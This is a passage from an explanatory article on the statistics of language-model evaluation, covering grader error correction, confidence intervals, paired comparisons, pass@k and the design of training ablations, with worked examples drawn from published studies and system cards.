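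Statisticians published this formula in 1978 for imperfect tests such as medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders. If the grader passes 69% of the answers from a new version of Heron, the true rate is (0.69 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7, or 70%. The new version is 10 points better than the old one, but the grader's pass rates for the two differ by only 7 points.

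So far the grader has at least ranked the two versions correctly. Suppose the new version writes more confidently, and the grader's specificity on the new version's answers falls to 0.7. The same judged rate of 69% then means a true rate of 0.39 / 0.6, or 65%, and half the improvement disappears. If the specificity fell to 0.6, the true rate would be 58%, and the new version would be worse than the old one.

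The method of Lee and colleagues still works if the share of good answers differs between the human-labelled sample and the test, but not if the grader's error rates differ. Those rates can change when one model writes longer answers or is from the same model family as the grader. The safest course is to have people label some answers from each version.

The grader's two error rates are also estimates. If Heron's builders measure them on 100 good and 100 bad answers, the corrected rate of 60% has a 95% range of about 7 points either way, even if the grader then scores a million more answers. The range would be about the same if people graded 200 of Heron's answers directly. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that on Chatbot Arena data, none of seven graders gave a more precise result than using all the human labels directly on the test. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did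 give a more precise result. A grader is more useful when one set of labels can be reused for many versions of a model, but this requires the grader's error rates to stay the same across versions.

Agnoli and colleagues used such a correction in their study of Google's AI search summaries. A small model checked whether the cited pages supported each statement. It agreed with people on 81 of 100 statements, and in 16 of the 19 disagreements it rejected a statement that people accepted. The share of statements it counted as supported was therefore probably too low, so the researchers also published a corrected estimate of 56.7%.

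The correction assumes that the human labels are right. If some are wrong, the measured error rates describe how often the grader disagrees with the labellers, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains. A lab can correct for this too, but only if it knows how often its labellers are wrong and if their mistakes are unrelated to the grader's.

### Calibrating a grader

To calibrate a grader, people first label a sample of answers without seeing its verdicts. The team then looks at where the grader disagreed with them, rewrites unclear criteria and tests the grader on fresh labels, since it has been tuned to the old ones. A random sample may contain too few bad answers to measure specificity. If Heron passes 95% of its tasks, 200 random answers will include only about 10 failures, so the team has to look for more.

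Anthropic recommends letting the grader answer "Unknown" when it doesn't have enough information, so that it doesn't make up a verdict. People should then grade the answers it marked "Unknown". If the team drops those answers instead, and they come mostly from one model's hardest tasks, that model's score will be too high.

Anthropic also recommends a separate grader for each criterion, so that a judgement about tone, for example, does not affect a judgement about accuracy. The evidence for this is mixed. When Mikhailov and colleagues asked about each criterion separately, the graders' agreement with people hardly changed, and it fell by 3 macro-F1 points when the graders also had to give reasons. Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when graders saw one criterion at a time. Those tests used older models, and the five criteria in PRIMEAPE were much broader than those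 in a good rubric. A lab can try both arrangements on its own labelled sample.

Once the grader is reliable, Anthropic considers occasional human review enough. Descript, whose agent edits videos, moved from manual grading to model graders, for example. Its product team wrote the criteria, and the company periodically checks the model's grades against human ones.

A lab should repeat the full check whenever it changes the grader or the model being graded. Replacing the grader can change scores more than a real improvement would. *MeditronFO* reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored higher on HealthBench at its lowest reasoning effort when Gemma graded it than at its highest effort when GPT-4.1 did. *MeditronFO* therefore compares models only under the same grader. Rewording the grader's instructions can also change the results. Mikhailov and colleagues tried three versions of their prompt,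 and the same grader came first with all three in only 4 of 35 combinations of language and criterion.

### Grading a stronger model

A lab's newest model may be better than any model available to grade it. Suppose a grader answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the lab uses its answers as the key. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. On the 20 questions the grader got wrong, a model gets credit only when it is wrong too. Model A therefore scores 95% and model B scores 90%, although B is better.

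*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this reversal happens whenever the models get right everything the grader gets right, and more. It also shows that a high agreement rate offers little protection, because a grader that agrees with the truth 90% of the time can still overrate one model by 10 points and underrate another by 10. Without knowing more about the grader's errors, a lab could trust the order of two models only if their scores differed by more than 20 points.

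A lab can remove the bias by having people label some of the answers. But Dorner and colleagues prove that if a grader is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it grades, no unbiased method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. Suppose Heron gets 950 of 1,000 questions right, and the grader is right 90% of the time on both correct and wrong answers. It marks 95 correct answers and 45 wrong ones as wrong, so about two-thirds of the failures it reports are its own mistakes. By Dorner and colleagues' formula, this grader would save at most about a quarter of the labels.

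In experiments on two benchmarks, using models as graders reduced the number of human labels needed by more than half only when leading models graded a much weaker one. But a lab that needs 500 expert labels instead of 1,000 still saves a good deal of money.

The usual reply is that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Dorner and colleagues agree, and their limit does not apply when grading is substantially easier than the task. BrowseComp, for example, asks agents to find obscure facts on the web. This may take many searches, but a grader with the reference answer can check the result immediately. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys newer graders that go through explicit checking steps before reaching a verdict.

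The reply is convincing when people have already specified what a good answer should contain, as physicians did for HealthBench. It is much weaker when the grader must determine whether an answer is right without that help, as when GPT-5 passed its own faulty programs. A rubric can also fail if it is incomplete. If Heron's answer mentions a drug interaction that the physicians missed, no criterion gives it credit, and a grader with less medical knowledge than Heron is unlikely to detect the gap in the rubric.

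## Telling a real difference from chance

Suppose Heron's current version, A, passes 80% of a benchmark's 500 tasks, and a new version, B, passes 82%. Customers will give Heron different tasks, so the lab needs to know whether B would do better on those too.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from Anthropic, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool that the designers could have used. A different sample would have given different scores, and a few formulas estimate how large the difference would be.

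### The error of a score

The standard error of a pass rate has the same formula as that of a win rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), with n now the number of tasks. Here p(1 − p) is the variance of a single result, which is its average squared distance from p if a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Averaging over n independent tasks divides the variance by n. For A:

SE = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

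B's standard error is 1.7 points. If two scores are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 1.7²), or about 2.5 points. The 2-point gap is smaller than that, and its 95% range (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from B being 2.9 points worse to 6.9 points better.

Launch charts can make scores look more precise than they are. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, labs often leave out error bars, and the bars they do draw almost always show one standard error. A bar of that length contains the true value only about 68% of the time.

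### Comparing the versions task by task

So far the calculation treats A and B as if they had taken different exams. In fact they attempted the same tasks, so an unusually easy sample would have raised both scores and left the gap much the same. The lab can use this by pairing the results:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 390 | 10 |
| A fails | 20 | 80 |

Each task scores +1 if only B passes it, −1 if only A does, and 0 otherwise. B alone passes 4% of the tasks and A alone 2%, so the average is 0.02 and the variance is 0.04 + 0.02 − 0.02², or 0.0596. The standard error falls to √(0.0596 / 500), about 1.1 points.

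Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a z-score of about 1.8. Researchers usually require 1.96, which two equally good models would exceed only 5% of the time. This falls just short, but if both versions cost the same to run, the lab should still ship B because it is more likely to be better. The threshold matters more when the lab wants to announce an improvement or build further work on it.

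Real models usually disagree more often than A and B do here. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, a study from Meta, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error was about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For A and B that would be 1.8 points, which would lower the z-score to 1.1. This rule is useful for reading leaderboards, which often omit results on individual tasks, but Wang tested it only on benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong.

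Counting how many benchmarks a model wins is a poor substitute for these calculations. In an example from Miller, an invented model called Galleon leads another, Dreadnought, by 2.5 points on a mathematics test with 5,000 questions. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, and by 2.7 points on a multilingual test. Only Galleon's lead is statistically significant. Miller calls the other two leads indistinguishable from noise, which slightly overstates the case. Each is about 1.5 standard errors, and together they give a z-score of about 2.2, so Dreadnought may well be better on at least one of those two tests.

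### How many tasks are enough

*Statistical power* is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. To have 80% power at the usual threshold, a lab needs this many tasks:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the difference / gap²

For A and B, with a variance of 0.0596 and a gap of 0.02, n is about 1,170 tasks. With 500 tasks, the lab had about a 45% chance of detecting a true 2-point gap. If the versions disagreed as often as Wang's rule predicts, the lab would need about 3,100 tasks.

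Detecting a large improvement takes far fewer tasks than detecting a small one. Anthropic suggests that a team building a new agent start with 20 to 50 tasks, because early changes tend to have large effects. If two versions of the agent get different results on 30% of 50 tasks, the team has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 20 percentage points in success rate, but it would probably miss a gap of 5.

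Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions and recommends at least 1,000 for new evals. The calculation uses a variance of 1/9, but the stated assumptions give 1/12, so the answer should be about 730. The example also assumes that a model's score on a question never varies between trials. With one trial per question and the variation Miller assumes elsewhere, a lab would need about 3,600 questions.

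### Groups of related tasks

All of these formulas assume that tasks are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong at once. Miller therefore recommends *clustered* standard errors:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same group. If results within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error hardly changes. If they are always identical, each group counts as a single question, so 500 tasks in 50 groups of ten would count as only 50, and A's standard error would rise from 1.8 points to 5.7.

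On Anthropic's models, correcting for clustering tripled the standard error for DROP, a reading test, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The correction nearly doubled the standard error for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, but added only about 10% for RACE-H, another reading test. Wang's study leaves out this correction, so its error estimates may be too small for benchmarks with clustered questions. Coding benchmarks could have the same problem, since SWE-bench takes all its tasks from 12 projects.

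### Repeating each task

A score also depends on luck within each task. If the lab runs K trials of each task and averages them, the variance of the final score is:

(variance between tasks + average variance between trials / K) / n

Running more trials of each task reduces only the variance between trials of the same task. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks, this accounts for two-thirds of the total variance with one trial per task. Two trials per task cut the total by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of trials can cut it by more than two-thirds.

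For multiple-choice questions that need no written reasoning, a lab can remove the variation between trials by recording the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. Miller advises against trying to remove it by lowering the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each piece of text. At zero temperature, a model will always get a true/false question right if it had a 60% chance of answering correctly, and always get it wrong if it had a 40% chance. That removes the variation between trials but exaggerates the differences between questions, and it can change the average score.

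Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, variation between repeated trials usually contributes more to the error than the choice of questions does. If a lab compares single, unpaired scores on HumanEval, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing the scores by question or averaging over trials reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

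The benefit was even larger for two versions of a model that Wang's colleagues had trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified. The error from trials was about six times the error from the choice of tasks, and averaging the results of five consecutive checkpoints raised the z-score from 1.7 to 3.5. If the ratio were the same for A and B, running ten trials per task would cut the standard error of their difference from 1.1 points to about 0.4, which would make a 2-point gap convincing. The lab would have to run ten times as many trials, but it would not have to write any new tasks.

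A lab can underestimate the error in a benchmark score by running the same questions several times and counting only the spread of the scores as error. Suppose two models score 50 and 52 on 100 true/false questions, and each model gives the same answers on every run. The spread is zero, but another 100 questions could easily reverse the order. The spread between runs is enough only if the lab cares about just those questions. Wang gives the example of important open problems, where a single solution is impressive in itself.

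### When the benchmark is small

These ranges rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell-shaped curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that this approximation fails on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks. If a model passes all of 20 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. If it passes 18, the 95% range runs from 77% to an impossible 103%.

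Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and checked how often each method's range contained the true pass rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% range contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. *Bootstrapping*, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the results, also gave ranges that were too narrow.

They recommend two replacements. The *Wilson interval* includes every true pass rate that could plausibly have produced the observed score, calculating the standard error separately for each rate. For 18 passes out of 20, it runs from 70% to 97%. The Bayesian alternative treats all pass rates as equally likely at first, then updates on the results. For 20 passes out of 20, it runs from 84% to 99.9%. The simulations also drew true pass rates evenly from all possible values, which favours the Bayesian method, but the Wilson interval did well too,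 without making that assumption.

For A's score on 500 tasks, the Wilson interval differs from the usual range by only about 0.2 points. The normal approximation is less accurate for the paired comparison, which depends on just 30 disagreements. If A and B were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and one side would win at least 20 of the 30 about 10% of the time. The normal approximation gives 7%. A benchmark can therefore be large enough to use this approximation for a single score but rather small to use it for a comparison.

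### Succeeding once or every time

An average score doesn't show whether a model is reliable. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do. If an agent has a 75% chance of success on each trial, its pass@3 is about 98% and its pass^3 is 42%.

The lab has to estimate these from n trials, of which c passed. The obvious estimate of pass@k, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, is too low on average. Take a task that a model passes half the time, so that its true pass@2 is 75%. If the lab runs two trials, the estimate is 0% when both fail, 75% when one passes and 100% when both do. These results occur with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, so the average estimate is 62.5%. The 2021 paper that introduced HumanEval gave an unbiased formula:

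pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no pass. In the example, the formula gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which average to the correct 75% when weighted by their probabilities. For pass^k, the equivalent formula is C(c, k) / C(n, k). The lab applies either formula to each task and averages the results.

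Suppose one version of Heron always passes the same 60% of tasks and never passes the rest, while another has a 50% chance on every task:

| | One trial | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady version | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Erratic version | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |

The erratic version is better for finding mathematical proofs, since a computer can check three attempts and keep the one that works. The steady version is better for booking flights, because customers expect it to work every time. The lab must calculate pass^k task by task, because cubing the steady version's average score would give 22% instead of the correct 60%.

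### A sober look at mathematics scores

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) examined how these errors had affected published research. Many papers claimed to have improved small models' mathematical reasoning, often based on results from AIME'24, which has only 30 competition problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points.

The researchers ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the *random seed*, the number that determines the random choices a model makes while writing. A model's score varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24 and 13 on AMC'23, which has 40 problems. Changing the temperature also changed scores by up to 15 points. When the researchers ran the same model on five computer clusters, its average score varied by up to 8 points. Switching the evaluation software left one model's score unchanged and lowered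 another's from 22.2% to 17.7%, though chance could explain that drop, with only three runs each.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small, with the temperature tuned for each model and enough room for it to finish its answer. They then retested published models under these conditions. Several of them started from a small model called R1-Distill and added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The table gives average scores over ten runs:

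| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

The Open-RS models were reported to gain 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but the retest found no significant improvement. DeepScaleR still gained about 8 points on both sets of problems, which is better evidence of a real improvement than any number of extra runs on the 2024 set alone.

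Oat-Zero used reinforcement learning to raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's AIME'24 score from 20.7% to 28.0%, but the model's AIME'25 score rose only from 8.7% to 8.8%. Models trained on written examples of reasoning improved more consistently on both tests.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested a claim that such training makes a model's answers less varied, so that pass@1 rises while pass@k falls, and found no general pattern of this kind. One model, II-Thought, did show it on AIME'24, where pass@1 rose by 2.5 points and pass@5 fell by 3.5, but that fall amounts to about one problem.

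### What labs report

These were small models from 2025 or earlier, but leading labs still rely on benchmarks of a similar size. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the detailed report published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, includes results on FrontierSWE v2 (34 tasks) and Terminal-Bench 4.0 (66 tasks).

Anthropic follows some of the advice. It normally averages five trials and keeps the default temperature. For two benchmarks, it ran at least ten trials per task and reported standard errors. But its summary table has no error bars and prints the best score in each row in bold, which Miller criticises. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 5's 89.5% is in bold because it is higher than Fable 5.1's 89.1%, a difference of about one task in 300.

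One of the standard errors also looks too small. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 over 15 trials per task, or 990 in total, and Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each model it tested. The simple formula gives 1.6 points for Fable 5.1 if all 990 trials count as independent, but Miller warns against treating 15 attempts at one task as if they were 15 different tasks. If tasks and trials each contribute half the variance of a single result, as Wang's model of task difficulty implies, the correct standard error is about 4.5 points.

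Anthropic does not say how it calculated the error. For Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks and a similar number of trials, it reports an error of 3.5 to 4.5 points. It says this error is larger because, on two-thirds of the tasks, a given model either nearly always passes or nearly always fails, so most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks. This is a good explanation, but a different method could also account for part of the difference in error between the two benchmarks.

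The smaller figure is still a rough guide for comparing models on the same 66 tasks, because much of the error from choosing the tasks cancels out. Even with that figure, Fable 5.1's 3.5-point lead over Opus 5 is only about 1.6 standard errors. Anthropic gives an error for each model on these benchmarks but not for the differences between models, which readers need to compare them.

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the checkpoint, the scaffold and the run. Yet Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the company raised one coding score from 57.7% to 57.9% after first publishing its announcement of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is also 57.9%, and on that benchmark the change would amount to about an eighth of a task. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2%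 to 2% and back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card does not give the number of items in the hallucination test. People outside OpenAI would need that number to calculate even the simplest standard error.

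## How an ablation study is run

Even after the lab has shown that the new version of Heron is better, it doesn't know which changes to keep for the next model if the two versions differ in five ways. To find out, it runs an ablation, which compares two models that differ in only one respect. If the data, the length of training and the test are the same for both, a difference in score that is too large to be chance must come from that change.

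Ablation means removal, but *AblationBench* (2025) notes that a study can also alter a component. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that holding everything else fixed includes the effort spent on tuning. One setting that gets tuned is the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the model. If Heron's builders try twenty learning rates for a new method and only one for the old, the new method may win because it was tuned more.

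### How Hugging Face built SmolLM3

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives an unusually detailed public account of this work. It describes the making of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) trained on 11 trillion tokens. The team relied on experiments because intuition about training is often wrong. Scientific papers, for example, can make a small model worse because their style is so narrow and specialised, even though they look like ideal training data.

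The team started from a proven baseline, an architecture whose weaknesses other developers had already found. For its main test model, it copied Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters, and trained the model on 45 billion tokens. Each run took about a day and a half on eight Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 300 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). The team also ran ablations on the full 3-billion-parameter model, using 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the eventual training data.

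To test the architecture, the team used the same data in every run (70% educational web pages, 20% Python code and 10% mathematics). To test data, it kept the architecture the same and varied the mixture. Researchers at the company have since run larger data experiments. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated over a trillion tokens of rephrased text to compare prompts, source texts and rephrasing models.

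The SmolLM3 team tested one change at a time. If a change helped, the team added it to the baseline and tested the next change against that. The team also accepted changes that saved time or memory without an unacceptable loss of quality, such as document masking. Training software packs short documents together into long sequences, and masking stops the model from using one document to predict the text of another. In the 1B test, masking left the loss and nearly all the scores unchanged, but the team adopted it because it speeds up training on long texts.

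To save time, the team used only 1,000 questions from most benchmarks. At a score near 50%, the standard error is 1.6 points, so by Wang's rule of thumb two models would have to differ by about 3 points on a single benchmark for the difference to be convincing. Smaller differences are convincing only if scores on several benchmarks move in the same direction. Hugging Face also advises checking, before any training, that the harness reproduces the published scores of known models. It recommends testing even minor software upgrades, in case they change the results.

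All this testing was expensive:

| Work on SmolLM3 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Main training run | 276,480 |
| Pretraining ablations | 69,120 |
| Mid-training ablations | 46,080 |
| Restart and debugging | 46,080 |

Ablations and debugging together took 161,280 GPU-hours, or 58% as many as the main run. The team ran over 100 ablations, so the ablations alone averaged less than 1,200 GPU-hours each. The true total may be higher, because these figures are based on 15 days of pretraining ablations, but the accompanying text gives 20. The extra five days would add about 23,000 GPU-hours.

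Hugging Face's team had to restart the main run after a trillion tokens. Past ablations help when this happens because engineers can start by checking whatever they had not tested. Hugging Face also describes a subtle bug in tensor parallelism, which splits a model's calculations across several chips. The ablations could not have exposed this bug because the 1B test model didn't need tensor parallelism.

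### Deciding what to hold fixed

Changing one thing in a model often changes another. A model's *attention heads* look up relevant earlier parts of the text. In the standard design, each head has its own record of that text, which takes up a lot of memory, but several heads can share a record to reduce this. Hugging Face tested sharing in a model with 32 heads. Using 4, 8 or 16 shared records worked about as well as using 32 separate ones, while using 1 or 2 was clearly worse.

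Sharing records also removes parameters. With the usual 16 layers, the model with separate records would have had 1.34 billion parameters, about 100 million more than the others, and might have scored better just because it was bigger. The team cut it to 14 layers, which made the sizes similar, but the models then differed in depth as well as in their attention heads. Narrowing the layers instead would have kept size and depth the same but made the models differ in width.

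Sometimes it's worth running both comparisons. Language models use one large table to turn tokens into numbers and another to turn numbers back into tokens, and a small model can save space by using the same table for both. Hugging Face trained three models to see whether it should:

| Tables | Layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 16 | 1.2 billion |
| Separate | 16 | 1.46 billion |
| Separate | 12 | 1.2 billion |

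The model with the shared table matched the larger model on every benchmark but one, so a second table adds little when the number of layers is the same. It also beat the 12-layer model, so when the total size is fixed, extra layers help more than a second table.

Settings can cause the same difficulty. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that the best learning rate rose with the square root of the number of answers a model learned from at each step. Going from 1,024 answers to 8,192 would call for a learning rate about 2.8 times as high, so a lab that compared the two sizes at a single learning rate would handicap one of them.

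A method that selects data needs a further control, in which the same amount of data is selected at random. Suppose Heron's builders use a filter to drop 30% of the training problems, and training takes less time with no loss of quality. Dropping a random 30% might have worked just as well. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this comparison, which separates the effect of the filter's choices from the effect of training on fewer problems.

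### Measuring a half-trained model

The obvious way to compare two training runs is by their *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, so a lower loss is better. Hugging Face considers the loss a good enough guide for many changes to the architecture.

Loss can mislead when an ablation changes the training data. If each model is tested on the kind of text it was trained on, a model trained on Wikipedia will have a lower loss than one trained on web pages, because Wikipedia's text is easier to predict, but it won't necessarily be more capable. Testing both models on the same text would remove this advantage, but would favour whichever model had trained on similar text.

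A new tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, also makes average losses per token impossible to compare directly. Suppose two models predict a paragraph equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one tokenizer splits the paragraph into 50 tokens and the other into 40, the average losses are 2.0 and 2.5. Average loss can also hide a change that helps only with mathematics, and models sometimes keep improving at tasks after their loss has levelled off.

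Teams therefore use benchmarks as well, but they need a question format that a weak model can handle. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) illustrates two formats with a question about what the Earth's core mainly consists of. The lettered format lists basalt, iron, magma and quartz as A to D, and the model must answer "B". The *cloze* format leaves out the list. The software puts each answer after the question and calculates the probability the model gives it. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice.

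Cloze questions work earlier in training than lettered multiple-choice questions because they are closer to what pretraining teaches. A model may learn that "iron" is a likely word in a text about the Earth's core long before it learns to match a fact to a letter and write the letter. Until then, it can only guess at lettered questions. With four options, every variant in the ablation scores about 25%, so the team can't tell which is better.

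Cloze scores need a correction for length, because a long answer has more tokens and so tends to be less probable. Suppose a question asks which gas plants absorb, and the log-probabilities are −4.2 for "oxygen" and −7 for "carbon dioxide". "Oxygen" has the higher raw score. Dividing each score by the number of characters in the answer gives −0.7 for "oxygen" and −0.5 for "carbon dioxide", so the correct answer now scores higher. Hugging Face uses this correction.

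Stronger models need to be tested with lettered questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gu and colleagues list published cloze scores of 59.4% for Llama 2 13B and 60.2% for Llama 3 8B. With lettered questions, the scores were 67.6% and 78.6%, which widened the gap from 0.8 points to 11. A lab that kept using cloze questions as its models improved could miss most of the progress. Hugging Face used cloze questions for its small ablations and added lettered questions in the main run.

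Small models also score close to zero on tasks such as writing a program. For these, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, an account of Ai2's open models, measured how probable a model finds a known correct answer:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the answer) / (bytes in the answer)

"Iron" is four bytes long. If the model's probability for it rises from 1/16 to 1/4, the measure falls from 1 to 0.5 bits per byte. The model has improved, even if it still assigns "magma" a higher probability and gets the question wrong. The number of bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer, so models with different tokenizers can still be compared. But the measure reflects only the probability of one written solution, and a model might solve the problem in another way.

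### Adding a component or removing one

Suppose Heron's builders have two ideas, X and Y, and test every combination:

| | Without Y | With Y |
|---|---|---|
| Without X | 60 | 62 |
| With X | 62 | 61 |

Researchers might test two changes, X and Y. If adding X to the baseline raises the score by 2 points, X looks helpful. If removing X from the complete system, which has both changes, raises the score from 61 to 62, X looks harmful. Both measurements are correct because the effect of X depends on whether Y is present, and the best system has only one of the two changes.

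The size of this interaction is the score with both changes, minus the score with each change alone, plus the baseline score. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026) uses this formula for its ablations. Here the interaction is 61 − 62 − 62 + 60, or −3. If the effects added up, the interaction would be zero and the complete system would score 64.

The SmolLM3 procedure would work well in this case, because after adopting X, the team would find that Y lowers the score and reject it. The procedure works less well when two changes help only in combination. Suppose the baseline scores 60, X alone scores 59, Y alone scores 59 and both together score 64. A team that tests each change against the baseline would reject both. Removing either one from the complete system lowers the score by 5 points, so adding up the two effects gives 10 points, even though the changes together raise the score by only 4.

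Testing every combination avoids these mistakes but soon takes too much compute. Ten changes have 1,024 combinations, and at 300 GPU-hours each, the runs would use more GPU-hours than SmolLM3's main training run. A *fractional factorial* design tests a carefully chosen subset instead. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes a study of four components that used eight of the 16 combinations. This design separated each component's own effect from the interactions between pairs, but it could not separate some of those interactions from each other.

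Ai2 used a less formal approach for Olmo 3's mid-training data. Its researchers tested data sources separately, then combined promising ones into complete mixtures and tested those centrally. The central tests also measured how well each model responded to post-training, which testing the base model alone would not have shown.

### Ablations in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A lucky answer early in training can therefore affect what the model tries later, so two runs of the same recipe can end up with different scores.

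The natural control is to train another model with the same recipe and a new random seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports doing this for fine-tuning, a form of post-training. Only the seed changed, yet the variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report. Testing a finished model on more questions does not reduce the variance between training runs.

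Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, calculates how many training runs a reliable comparison needs. The formula is the one for statistical power, with training runs in place of tasks:

runs per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² / gap²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe. In Verma's experiments, which ran on one or a few chips, σ was about 5 points. Detecting a 5-point improvement would then take 16 runs of each version, a 3-point improvement 44, and a 2-point improvement nearly 100.

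Other setups vary much less between runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports three runs of each recipe for reinforcement learning on programming problems. The standard deviation was about half a point for a 32-billion-parameter model and up to one point for a 7-billion-parameter model. With a standard deviation of one point, four runs per version would be enough to detect a 2-point gain. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but these estimates are so far below Verma's figure that a lab has to measure the noise in its own setup.

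Published ablations can be hard to judge without that number. *R^3* (2026) reports that removing one component of a training method lowered its AIME'24 score from 47.50% to 35.62%. AIME'24 has 30 problems, and 47.50% of 30 is 14.25, so the score must be an average over several attempts. Averaging reduces the effect of chance in the model's answers, but only repeating the training could show how much of the drop was due to chance differences between training runs.

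Picking the best of many short runs adds another error. *ReVision3D* (2026) describes a search in which a designer proposed ten training recipes for a medical imaging model. The researchers trained each for 100 steps and then retrained the two strongest for 400, and the early gains disappeared. Some loss is to be expected, because if ten recipes are equally good and σ is 5 points, the best will appear nearly 8 points better than average by luck.

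### ScaleRL

Rankings can also change because one recipe learns quickly and levels off while another learns slowly and goes further. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study led from Meta that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, dealt with this by fitting a curve to each run:

score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

C is the computing time used so far, M is the computing time at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. Suppose two recipes both start at 20% and have a B of 1. The fast one has a ceiling of 50% and an M of 1,000 GPU-hours, while the slow one has a ceiling of 60% and an M of 3,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the fast recipe leads by 35% to 30%. Their scores are equal at 5,000, and at 16,000 the slow recipe leads by 54% to 48%. A lab that stopped both runs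 at 4,000 GPU-hours would wrongly choose the fast recipe.

Khatri and colleagues varied the batch size, the number of answers the model learns from at each step. Small batches looked better early on, but larger ones overtook them. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the number of attempts per problem, in experiments that took about 120,000 GPU-hours. With few attempts, a model improved quickly and then levelled off, while with more attempts it kept improving for longer.

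The researchers first tested changes to a baseline, mostly in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours on an 8-billion-parameter model, and combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then returned one component at a time to its old setting and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours. Three runs of the full recipe showed that the estimated ceiling could vary by about 2 points either way.

One component, more precise arithmetic in the final layer, gave very different results in the two stages. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text, and the extra precision reduces this mismatch. Adding it to the baseline raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, but removing it from the finished recipe made little difference. The finished recipe used a different loss function, and the extra precision helps most with the type used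 in the baseline. Khatri and colleagues kept it anyway, and the recipe performed better with it on a larger model.

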